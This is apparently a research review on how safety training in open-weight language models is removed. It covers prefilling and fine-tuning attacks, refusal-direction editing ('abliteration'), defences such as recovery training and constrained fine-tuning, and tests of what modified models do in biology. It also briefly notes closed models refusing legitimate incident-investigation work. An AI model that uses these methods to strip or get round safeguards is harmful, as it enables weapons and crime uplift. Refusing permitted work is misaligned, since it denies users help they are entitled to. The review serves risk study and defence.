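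Something similar may explain why models lose refusals by accident. Chat models also learn to begin helpful responses with stock phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!". Many fine-tuning datasets omit these phrases and start with the answer, which again produces large gradients at the opening. These gradients may damage refusals, which start in the same place. The team fine-tuned Llama 2 to summarise conversations and, separately, to turn questions into database queries. Attack success rates reached 22.1% and 13.6% after the first ten steps, and were 25.5% and 14.9% after more than 600.

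Another of their results supports this explanation, although they ran the test for a different purpose. Starting with smaller training steps and gradually increasing them reduced the attack success rate from 23.4% to 3.8% for the summaries and from 15.4% to 3.3% for the database queries, and the model learned the tasks just as well. A company that wants to keep its model's refusals could do this at almost no cost. With the harmful examples, the rate barely changed, from 88.9% without the gentler start to 89.4% with it.

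### Recovery examples

If safety training fails because it never covers answers that begin harmfully, an obvious remedy is to include some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which a harmful answer breaks off after up to 100 tokens and a refusal follows, a sequence that a human writer would be unlikely to produce. They trained Llama 2 on these recovery examples together with ordinary instructions paired with the original model's responses.

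| Attack on Llama 2 | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Repeated sampling | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% |
| Fine-tuning on a hidden trigger phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The model lost little of its usefulness. A judge preferred its responses to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8% before the training. Per-token KL divergence from the base model also rose at later positions, as the team intended.

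Recovery training defends well against prefilling but poorly against fine-tuning. It lowered the attack success rate after fine-tuning to 55.2%, but an attacker who has the weights can train for longer or try other examples. It was better at preventing accidental loss of safety training. After fine-tuning on conversation summaries, the attack success rate was 2.1%, compared with 23.4% without recovery training. The team could only add recovery examples to a finished chat model, because Meta had not released its safety training data. Including them from the beginning might work better.

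### Constrained fine-tuning

The second remedy changes the fine-tuning instead of the model. If the damage happens mainly in the first few tokens, then limiting how far those tokens can move should prevent most of it. The team's method multiplies the usual gradient at each token by a weight:

w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

Here r is the token's probability under the fine-tuned model divided by its probability under the original, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start r is 1, so w is 1 and training proceeds as normal. Once training has made a token ten times more likely, w depends heavily on β. For the second to fifth tokens, β is 2, so w falls to 0.02 and further training barely changes the token's probability. For later tokens, β is 0.1 and w is still 0.89.

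After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the constrained Llama 2 had an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for normal fine-tuning. For Gemma, the figures were 1.9% and 81.6%. The model could still learn legitimate tasks, though it got 37.4% of school mathematics problems right instead of 41.7%.

The team also varied where the constraint applied. A weak constraint on every token left the attack success rate at 86.2%. A strong one on every token cut it to 0.5%, but the model then got only 2.1% of the mathematics problems right. Protecting only the opening tokens gave most of the safety with little loss of accuracy, which is good evidence that fine-tuning weakens safety mostly by changing those tokens. But the method depended on starting with small training steps. Without them, the attack success rate after training on harmful examples was 29.1%.

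The constraint works only if whoever runs the fine-tuning uses it. Qi and colleagues proposed it for companies that sell fine-tuning as a service. Such a company can also mix refusals into its customers' data, but a person who has downloaded the weights can leave out both the constraint and the refusals.

### The refusal direction

Other researchers looked for refusal inside the network. As a model processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. One can think of the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where a direction is a particular pattern of increases and decreases in those numbers.

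In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model's activations, they found a single direction that refusal depended on. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also made the removal permanent with a small edit to the weights, which they describe as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning, with little effect on the model's other abilities.

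Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 have regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a different direction for each of 11 types of refusal. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble other types, such as a model's statement that it lacks some ability. But all the types seem to share a core, and pushing the activations along any of the directions has much the same effect on how often the model refuses.

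Five dimensions are still very few out of thousands. This probably helps explain why LoRA, which can respond to only a handful of combinations of its inputs, removed refusals as well as full fine-tuning did. It also fits with shallow alignment, since a few patterns in the activations could make the model likely to open with a refusal, which it then continues like any other text. However, this method edits the weights without fine-tuning, so even universal use of constrained fine-tuning would not protect against it.

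An attack can suppress a model's refusal without removing its internal representation of harm. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and others (2025), who found separate directions for whether a request is harmful and whether to refuse it.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, built a defence on that remaining signal. Chat software inserts a marker into the text to show where the model's turn begins. In safety training this marker comes just before every refusal, and the team found that the model's activations at the marker distinguish harmful conversations from harmless ones very well. Their method inserts the marker again at intervals during the response. One version then lets the model continue briefly to check whether it refuses. The other applies a simple classifier to the activations and stops the response if it detects harm.

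The classifier stopped nearly all harmful answers, even when the model was already 2,500 tokens into one. It still worked after the team fine-tuned the models on harmful data, catching about 90% of harmful answers from Gemma 2 and nearly all from Llama 2. So the fine-tuning removed the refusals without erasing the information that would have justified them.

A user who controls the model can switch the checks off, as with any separate filter, so Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for models running on a company's own servers.

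### Are current models still shallow?

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old, small models, but prefilling also works on newer ones, even though developers have had time to respond to the 2024 paper. The same study by Zhang and colleagues tested several newer models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss. With the first 25 tokens of a harmful answer in place, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from about 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model that the team considers deeply aligned, refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 prefilled tokens.

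These figures may make the models look somewhat worse than they are, because the team searched the next 50 tokens for stock refusal phrases and so counted harmless generalities as failures. But Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, also found that prefilling worked against all the major open-weight models of the time, although some large reasoning models partly resisted the more generic versions of the attack.

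Recovery training has not held up especially well in later tests either. A version of Gemma 2 trained this way refused between 47% and 61% of requests after 500 harmful tokens, depending on the test set. That is far better than the original model, which refused almost none, but it suggests that the training moved the weak point further into the response. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions then cut the trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

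Depth may not be quite the right target. Lyu and colleagues placed short harmful passages in the middle of refusals by Llama 2 and Gemma 2, and the models continued with harmful text more than 75% of the time. Recovery training reduced the attack's success rate on Llama 2 to 18–34%, depending on the length of the passage, and training on this type of interruption reduced it to 3–6%. The team concludes that models need to learn to recover anywhere in a response.

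In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried to deepen alignment by changing the order of the training examples. They started from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. Their version, Staged-Competence, sorts the pairs by difficulty. A pair is easy if the model's answer before this training resembles the safe response more than the unsafe one. Training goes from easy pairs to hard ones in three stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced.

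They applied it to Llama 3, Qwen3 and Yi-1.5 models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, using copies without their original guardrails so that any safety had to come from the new training. To measure depth, they took unsafe responses and calculated, at each position t,

δ(t) = ln P(token t, before training) − ln P(token t, after training)

A higher value means training has made the unsafe token less likely. Total suppression over the response was about three times as large with Staged-Competence as with standard DPO. At positions 20 to 100, the average was 3.3 with standard DPO, which made a typical unsafe token about 27 times less likely, and 9.0 with Staged-Competence, which made it about 8,000 times less likely.

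Even standard DPO therefore had a considerable effect well past the opening. This is not very surprising, because DPO directly lowers the probability of the unsafe responses in its training pairs, and the test responses came from the same collection. But standard DPO did not make the model robust, since prefilling still worked on Qwen3 60.0% of the time, compared with 23.5% after Staged-Competence. None of the five attacks in the study changed the weights, so the results don't show whether the deeper training would survive fine-tuning.

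*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes safety training in current models as shallow, but it cites the 2024 paper for this. Its own per-token test used a model trained to assess a request before deciding whether to answer. In that model, the effect of safety training is spread across the assessment and peaks near the decision, so safety training does not have to be shallow.

"Shallow" still fairly describes how most current open-weight models respond to prefilling. There is less evidence about their internal probabilities, because Qi and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues measured only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Current models also remain easy to modify, whatever the reason. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open-weight models they tested.

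### Which findings needed the weights

Outside researchers could have made some of these measurements on a closed model, but not the ones that best explain the problem.

| Measurement | What it requires | Possible through a service? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals with stock openings | The model's responses | Yes |
| Prefilling a chat model | Control over how the response begins | If the provider allows it |
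| Prefilling a base model with a refusal | The base model | If the provider offers the base model |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | A way to train the model | If the provider sells fine-tuning |
| Per-token KL divergence | Full probabilities from the base and chat models | Not normally |
| Gradients at each token | The weights | No |
| The refusal direction | Activations, and a way to change them | No |

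Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude in 2024, and Zhang and colleagues could test Claude Sonnet 4 without its weights. The version of their defence that waits for a refusal also works through an API, but the version that uses a classifier needs the model's activations. They got their long harmful answers from a GPT model they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. That model complied with every harmful request they gave it, so fine-tuning could still remove a closed model's refusals two years after the 2023 attacks.

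Per-token KL divergence between a chat model and its base model is difficult to measure even for some open-weight models, because the developer has published only the chat version. Outsiders can test how that version responds to prefilling but can't measure what safety training changed.

An attacker needs much less access to a model than a researcher does, because fine-tuning removes refusals even if the attacker never examines the gradients. Researchers need the weights or the developer's cooperation to find out why fine-tuning works, or to check a developer's claim of deeper alignment.

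## Modified models in circulation

Someone who wants a chat model that doesn't refuse requests can now download one for free instead of modifying one themselves. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, hosts thousands of them. Researchers and journalists have counted and tested these models, but know much less about who uses them and for what.

### Removing refusals without training

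The people who make these models have largely stopped using fine-tuning. After researchers showed in 2024 that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, independent developers began editing that direction out of popular models, a technique they call abliteration. It requires some harmful requests to locate the direction, but no harmful answers and no training run. Free software now automates it. In May 2026, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story on WXXI News, reported that abliterated models on Hugging Face outnumbered those altered in other ways. The finding came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security.

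Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, told NPR that removing safety training used to require a senior data scientist at a leading lab and now takes a $400 laptop. He exaggerates how hard it was, since Lermen and colleagues did it cheaply in 2023. But they had to produce thousands of training examples and know how to use them, and users of the newer software don't have to do either.

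In May 2026, the Financial Times used such software to remove the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The software's author also claimed to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, The Irish Times' reprint of the Financial Times article. Google called the technique "a known technical challenge facing all open models".

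In *One Pass to Break Them All*, Orr (2026), Alice's chief technology officer, applied the technique to five chat models from different developers, with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Each model received 110 direct requests in six categories, including biological weapons, malware and phishing. The models complied with 5.8% of the requests before the edit and 98.0% afterwards. One model went from refusing all 110 requests to answering all 110. Another AI model judged the responses, with a manual check, and partial answers counted as refusals, so lenient scoring doesn't explain the rise. Strong safety training in the original model gave no protection in this sample, which was small and included no very large models.

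Orr also tested a model that its makers had fine-tuned to be uncensored. It still refused 42.7% of the requests, and after abliteration it complied with 97.3%. This may be one reason people prefer abliteration, the newer technique. But fine-tuning removed nearly all refusals in the 2023 experiments, so this model may be a poor example of what fine-tuning can do.

### One modification, many users

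Once someone publishes a modified model, nobody else has to pay to remove its refusals. Orr mentions a modified 72-billion-parameter model with 398,000 downloads. Volkov spent $2.50 on fine-tuning a model of about that size. If the model Orr mentions cost the same to modify, the cost per download would be less than a thousandth of a cent.

Users only need to know how to run a modified model, not how to fine-tune one. After one person modifies a model, others compress it to fit on smaller machines. One contributor had published 187 compressed versions by March 2026. A modified model is more convenient than a jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals, because each user must repeat the jailbreak and the provider of a closed model can learn to block it.

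The remaining cost is running the model. Crimson Flare, a research group that published a report on uncensored models in 2026, estimates that about 87% of households could run some of them on hardware they already have, according to Sama News' *تحذيرات أمنية*. The estimate doesn't cover every model, and small models run on far more machines than large ones but generally know less. People without the hardware can pay for access. SC Media reported in September 2026 on a company that sells abliterated models as an online service, lets customers add their own guardrails and does not yet check identities robustly.

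The operator of such a service could at least keep records and close accounts. NCITE (2026) describes running a model on one's own computer as untraceable by anyone, including law enforcement. That is a little too strong, since police who seized the computer could presumably find the model and perhaps the conversations, but they would need some other reason to seize it.

### Counting models and downloads

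Counts published in 2025 and 2026 put the number of modified models anywhere from about 3,500 to 29,000, mainly because people count different things. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works against terrorist activity online, gave the highest count, which appeared in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* in October 2026. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), an academic study, drew on 8,608 repositories, the pages where people publish model files.

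| Source | Date of count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| WXXI News | 2024 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | About 600 |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | Published October 2025 | Repositories used to study safety-modified models | 8,608 |
| Orr | March 2026 | Hugging Face models with the tag "abliterated" | Over 4,800 |
| WXXI News | May 2026 | Abliterated models on Hugging Face | Over 6,000 |
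| The Irish Times | May 2026 | Models made with one piece of software, by its author's count | Over 3,500 |
| NCITE | September 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 5,000 |
| CBS News | Late September 2026 | Hugging Face repositories advertising models as uncensored or without safeguards | Over 29,000 |

The tenfold rise from 2024 to May 2026 is the most useful comparison, because both figures cover the same kind of model on the same site. NCITE's September figure is lower than NPR's May figure, but NCITE also says the number is rising steadily, so it probably used an older or more cautious count.

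The 29,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the finding that abliterated models outnumber the others. Either the number of abliterated models grew enormously over the summer, or most repositories that advertise a lack of safeguards don't use the word "abliterated". NCITE's ranking may therefore depend on which labels it searched for. Labels are also only the uploader's claims, and many repositories hold variants of the same few models. A single publisher in Orr's study accounted for 54.

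The download figures are less reliable. Orr gives a total of 3.5 million downloads for the 4,800 tagged models. Two months later, the software's author told the Financial Times that models made with his program had been downloaded 13 million times. His figure covers fewer models but is nearly four times as high, and I don't see how two months of growth could explain the gap. They may have counted different models or different periods. Both men also had some reason to prefer a large number, since the software's author promotes his program and Orr's company sells protection against misuse.

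Neither figure is a number of people. One enthusiast may download dozens of versions, and an automated system may fetch the same file repeatedly. The count also leaves out copies that people share privately. Orr (2026) nevertheless announced the results to Alice's readers in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* under the words "Millions Download Dangerous LLMs". The data can support a claim of millions of downloads, but they don't show that millions of people made them.

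### Lawful uses

Many users probably have no interest in weapons. Schwartz himself told NPR that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police might use them to simulate attacks. Several people on X said they used abliterated models to make pornography. The software's author objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone's models may discuss.

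Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CBS News that research shows people should not equate "abliterated" with "harmful". As an example, he said Hugging Face turned to Chinese open-weight models to investigate the July 2026 attack on its servers after advanced closed models refused to help. This is good evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate work, but weaker evidence that abliteration is useful, because Jernite did not say that the Chinese models were modified.

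Nobody has published a breakdown of what people use modified models for, and it is hard to see how anyone could, because people can run these models privately on their own computers. That privacy attracts hospitals and security researchers, but it also hides criminal use.

### What the models answered

In the tests by the Financial Times and Alice, modified models responded to requests about biological weapons, malware and child exploitation. This confirms that ready-made tools work on well-known models outside a research project. The newspaper did not report how many requests it made or whether a specialist checked the answers. One of its example requests was for a toxicology figure, which is much easier to supply than a working procedure.

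In Orr's study, compliance with the 20 biological requests rose from 12.5% to 99.2% across all six models. The results have a similar limit, though, because Orr capped each response at 512 tokens, roughly a page of text, and acknowledges that the study measured whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct or useful. The modified models often warned that the content was dangerous and then provided it, which fits the evidence that recognising harm and refusing can be separate processes in a model.

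Tech Against Terrorism has run the broadest tests. Its first benchmark, announced in July 2026 in *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), put almost 2,500 requests to 27 models. Two abliterated models complied with 89% and 100% of the requests they received. The October version covered more than 130 models, and every abliterated model failed. One small Llama model from 2024 scored 97 out of 100 for refusing before modification and about 3 afterwards.

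The group also found that simply describing the same request as research raised compliance across the 27 models from 17% to 42%. A modified model therefore gives someone willing to lie less of an advantage than the drop from 97 to 3 suggests, although it is still more reliable and leaves no record with a provider.

The July announcement says that around a third of all responses gave "usable uplift" beyond what a web search easily finds. This compares responses with search results but doesn't measure whether anyone would do better at the task. According to CBS News, the October report acknowledges that the benchmark tests only whether a model supplies the content, not whether the user could do anything with it.

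### Extremist interest

The clearest reports of misuse concern ordinary crime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) cites research showing that cybercriminals increasingly run malicious services on uncensored models. Alice found a forum where one user wanted an AI model to help with scam calls and another recommended software for removing guardrails.

There is much less evidence about terrorists. NPR mentioned a member of a pro-ISIS chatroom who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives for an attack. The original account, Counter Extremism Project's *Extremist Content Online*, describes a query to an online platform in January 2026 and the user's claim that the paid version would give instructions for making explosives. The project's researchers asked the free version for such instructions and did not get them. The account does not establish that the platform used a modified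 open model or that the user could carry out an attack.

NCITE directly compared a model with guardrails to an abliterated one. When asked for a plan to attack a public celebration, the first refused and the second gave step-by-step instructions. NCITE researchers also let members of Congress question such models in April and September 2026. These demonstrations show how the models respond to people posing as terrorists and that the models are easy to get, but not how many terrorists have used them. The House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026) says NCITE found extremists "increasingly turning" to unrestricted models, but gives no figures or cases.

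Tech Against Terrorism's own records suggest caution about that claim. By July 2026 it had logged over 30 public cases of people getting practical help from AI with terrorist, extremist or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths, though a link doesn't mean that a death would not have happened without the AI's help. They also cover AI tools of any kind. In October it said it had found no evidence of terrorists or extremist groups using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Given the 30 cases, it presumably meant abliterated models.

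Crimson Flare warns mostly about what could happen. A1.ro's *Cum ar putea AI să ajute teroriștii* quotes the group's report as calling capable uncensored models on ordinary hardware a serious and growing threat to national security, and says the group fears they could guide inexperienced people through making weapons. Yet Origo's *Baljós figyelmeztetés* (2026) notes that in the same report the group considers the risk of a chemical or biological terrorist attack generally very low, because such weapons are technically difficult to produce. La Nouvelle Tribune adds that the report does not establish that a novice could build a working weapon with AI alone. Practical knowledge, equipment and specialist skills would still be needed.

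As of mid-October 2026, no public case shows a modified open model contributing to a biological attack. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) treats the first major biological, chemical or cyber terrorist attack enabled by any AI model as a future event.

This absence is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for closed models. *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI* (Elgan, 2026) draws on an Anthropic report from September about weapons work by its customers, including missile development by people in Yemen and attempts to develop biological weapons. The headline overstates those attempts, but Anthropic could detect them because the work ran through Claude. If the same people had used a downloaded model, its developer would have had nothing to report. Investigators would probably learn of the work only from an arrest,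 a seized computer or the attack itself.

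## What modified models can do in biology

Compliance rates don't measure how much biology a modified model knows, which depends on the original model and on what the attacker has done to it.

Removing refusals gives the user access to the knowledge already in the model but adds none. Further training in biology can make the model more capable than it was on release. Bengio and colleagues list the two as different routes to misuse. Removing refusals can cost a few dollars, whereas improving a model's abilities in biology takes expert material and much more computing.

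### Why the released version is the wrong one to test

Developers of open-weight models have often estimated the possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. This can be misleading, because an attacker has no reason to keep the model as released. For example, OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, which it released in August 2025, on a set of long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored about zero because it always refused. A copy that OpenAI had trained to comply and to do better at biology scored above the roughly 20% that human experts achieve.

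Comparing a released model with one that has had its refusals removed and received extra biology training mixes the effects of the two changes. Separating them requires testing three versions. Suppose the released model scores 0% on a test, a version without refusals scores 25%, and a version that also has the extra training scores 30%. Removing the refusals exposed 25 points of existing ability, and the training added 5. An attacker could get the 25 points for a few dollars, but only a much better equipped one could get the other 5. Both figures matter when deciding whether to release a model, and neither can be calculated from refusal rates.

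### The gpt-oss experiment

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. The researchers named their method malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect harmful data and at least a million dollars for GPU time. That budget is at least 5,000 times what Lermen and colleagues spent on Llama 2. The attacker can't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, and so has a reason to start from gpt-oss.

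The team trained one version with reinforcement learning, as in ordinary safety training, but rewarded it for answering unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities on tests such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

For the biology version, the team combined this training with practice in using a web browser, so that the model learned to alternate between reasoning, searching and reading. OpenAI's earlier work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biology tests. The team also trained the model on specialist biology material, including exercises in spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols, because it had lagged furthest behind experts there in early experiments.

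They compared the result with a non-refusing version of o3, a closed OpenAI model. This version stood in for what an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts. They also compared the result with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

OpenAI's main criterion was the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. OpenAI had determined that o3 was below that level, so a modified gpt-oss that did no better than o3 would probably be below it too.

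### Results by test

OpenAI used four main biology tests. The expert scores below come from the paper and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A "strong expert" is one who scored higher than about 80% of the experts tested.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against the other open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above | No clear difference |
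| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that people usually pick up in the field | 63% for a strong expert, 80% for the experts' most common answers | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly ahead of DeepSeek R1 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in protocols that are not online | 36.4% for a strong expert | Below | Ahead of all three |

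The fine-tuned model was good at recalling and writing about biology but poor at working out why an experiment had failed. On ProtocolQA, every model scored below 42%, the median score of the 19 scientists who took the test.

The tacit knowledge result is the most concerning. Every model in the comparison, including the open ones, beat a strong individual expert. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that the best came within five points of the 80% mark, and puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model. However, Wallace and colleagues report the fine-tuned gpt-oss one point ahead of o3 on this test. The order may have changed because their paper used a near-final copy of gpt-oss and the model card used the release version. The gap is too small to support any conclusion, since it changes direction between two nearly identical copies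 and some of the tests have margins of error several points wide.

On the other three tests, o3 did better than the fine-tuned model. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, covering work with pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare expert knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. SecureBio also had experts probe the model by hand and judged it less reliable and less thorough than o3. Overall, the fine-tuned model can reasonably be described as below o3, but by a small margin.

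Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and giving the model a browser. Taking the model's most common answer over several attempts at the same question did not help further. If they are right, an attacker with a million dollars would have less of an advantage over an ordinary one than the budget suggests, because refusals are cheap to remove and the released gpt-oss can already use a browser. But part of the improvement came from training the model to browse better, which an ordinary attacker might not be able to do.

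The cybersecurity results support this reading. The original gpt-oss never refused a request in those tests, so training it to comply could not uncover abilities that refusals had hidden, and the browser rarely helped. Scores on the hardest set of hacking puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and abandoning promising approaches too early, which more hacking practice did little to correct.

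### Marginal capability and the decision to release

To see what releasing gpt-oss would add, Wallace and colleagues compared the ordinary model, without browsing, with the other open models. On most tests, at least one of the others already scored about as well or better. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

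The comparison between the fine-tuned gpt-oss and other open models was not quite fair, as the researchers acknowledge. They fine-tuned only gpt-oss, and for the most part only gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models could browse the web. The other open models would presumably have scored higher with the same treatment. This strengthens the conclusion about gpt-oss, because its true lead over them was probably smaller than the scores suggest. It also means that the open models already in circulation were probably more capable, if misused, than the study shows.

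The case that gpt-oss added little also depended partly on timing, and it would have been noticeably weaker a few weeks earlier. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's assessment. While the work was under way, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI found both models competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

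Marginal risk is a poor guide if every developer relies on it. If ten releases in a row each score 2 points higher than the last on some dangerous skill, each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the tenth is 18 points above the first. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem and argue that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI considered both kinds of risk for gpt-oss. Its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

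OpenAI says the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", though it had other considerations too. Wallace and colleagues did not claim to settle the overall level of risk. Still, the decision is a clear case of a developer using a worst-case test, rather than a refusal rate, to help decide whether to publish weights.

### OpenAI testing its own model

OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, and it also chose the tests, the comparison models and how much effort to put into making the model dangerous. The effort matters most because weak malicious fine-tuning makes the model look safer, and an outsider has trouble telling whether the model lacks dangerous capabilities or the fine-tuning failed to bring them out.

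Some of what OpenAI did reduces this worry. It used its own reinforcement-learning system, which is presumably better than most attackers could obtain. It published some unflattering results, such as gpt-oss beating every open competitor on TroubleshootingBench. It also gave an early draft and unpublished details to SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang, and held a one-hour question session with them. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. OpenAI created TroubleshootingBench and added some of the training in debugging protocols partly because of these recommendations.

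One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI declined was to let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best one. OpenAI had tried this in part of the cybersecurity work and expected little benefit from doing it everywhere. That may well be right, but an outside tester with the same access could have checked.

Wallace and colleagues also list ways a real attacker might do better. Their training dataset was fairly small, their software tools were basic, and an attacker could train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The study therefore gives a good estimate of the worst case with mid-2025 methods, but not an upper limit.

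An attacker with a million-dollar budget also doesn't fit well with a threshold about novices. Few novices could assemble the training data, according to the paper. But they wouldn't need to if a skilled group published its modified model, as people already do with abliterated models.

### Open models since gpt-oss

The comparison models are now more than a year old. By August 2025, o3 was already no longer the most worrying closed model, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by only several months. If that held for biology, open models as capable as ChatGPT agent would have appeared by some time in 2026. Wallace and colleagues expected something similar, and warned that even small open models might reach High if progress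 continued at the same pace.

Moonshot has since replaced Kimi K2 with Kimi K3. According to CBS News, the company says K3 still trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some of them in certain categories. Moonshot's example was rebuilding software, which is little evidence of what K3 can do in biology.

Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist, leads research on AI and biotechnology at the American think tank RAND, where her team tested several open-weight models. In an October 2026 interview with RAND, she said the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could obtain such a model and strip its safeguards.

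Guerra's team has no model to sell, so its finding is a useful check on OpenAI's. It also appears to go further, since Wallace and colleagues found that the open models of 2025 were mostly somewhat behind o3. Guerra's summary is good evidence that open models are close to the frontier, but we can't tell from it how close, because in the interview she did not name the models or the tests, or give any scores or costs. "Quite comparable" could mean a gap of one point or ten, and the result might differ between answering questions and planning experiments.

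The danger of a near-frontier open model depends on what frontier models can do. Guerra said in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) that biological capabilities were advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". The developers of closed models have been more cautious. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background to develop biological weapons. Those precautions mostly don't carry over to a downloaded model, so an open model that is nearly as capable as a closed one can have far weaker protections.

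### Models with few refusals to remove

Some open-weight models hardly refuse biology requests even before modification. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that assesses AI risks, tested Z.AI's open-weight model GLM-5.2 through Z.AI's own service, and the model refused none of the biology tasks. For requests like those, removing the model's refusals would change very little. The released version already shows roughly what an attacker without special skills could get, and only training that makes the model better at biology could add much.

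A refusal rate of zero can also reflect the choice of tasks. The released gpt-oss has extensive safety training, yet it refused a substantial share of questions on only one of OpenAI's four main biology tests, because the other three ask about ordinary laboratory problems. Safety training can't easily block such questions without also blocking students and working scientists. So even if no one could remove a model's refusals, it would still provide a good deal of relevant help.

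The SaferAI result also weakens the usual contrast between a developer's service and a downloaded copy. Z.AI could have screened the requests on its own servers, but its service evidently let them through.

### How other developers test

Outsiders have much less information about most open-weight models than about gpt-oss. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They proposed four practices for evaluating open models in proportion to those risks, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

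These figures describe only the testing, so a family that met none of the four could still be harmless, and many small models probably are. A developer may also have run tests that it never published. But a government that wanted to know the worst-case biological capability of a typical open-weight model would probably have to commission the tests itself, because the developer's documents would not contain that information.

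### What question-answering scores leave out

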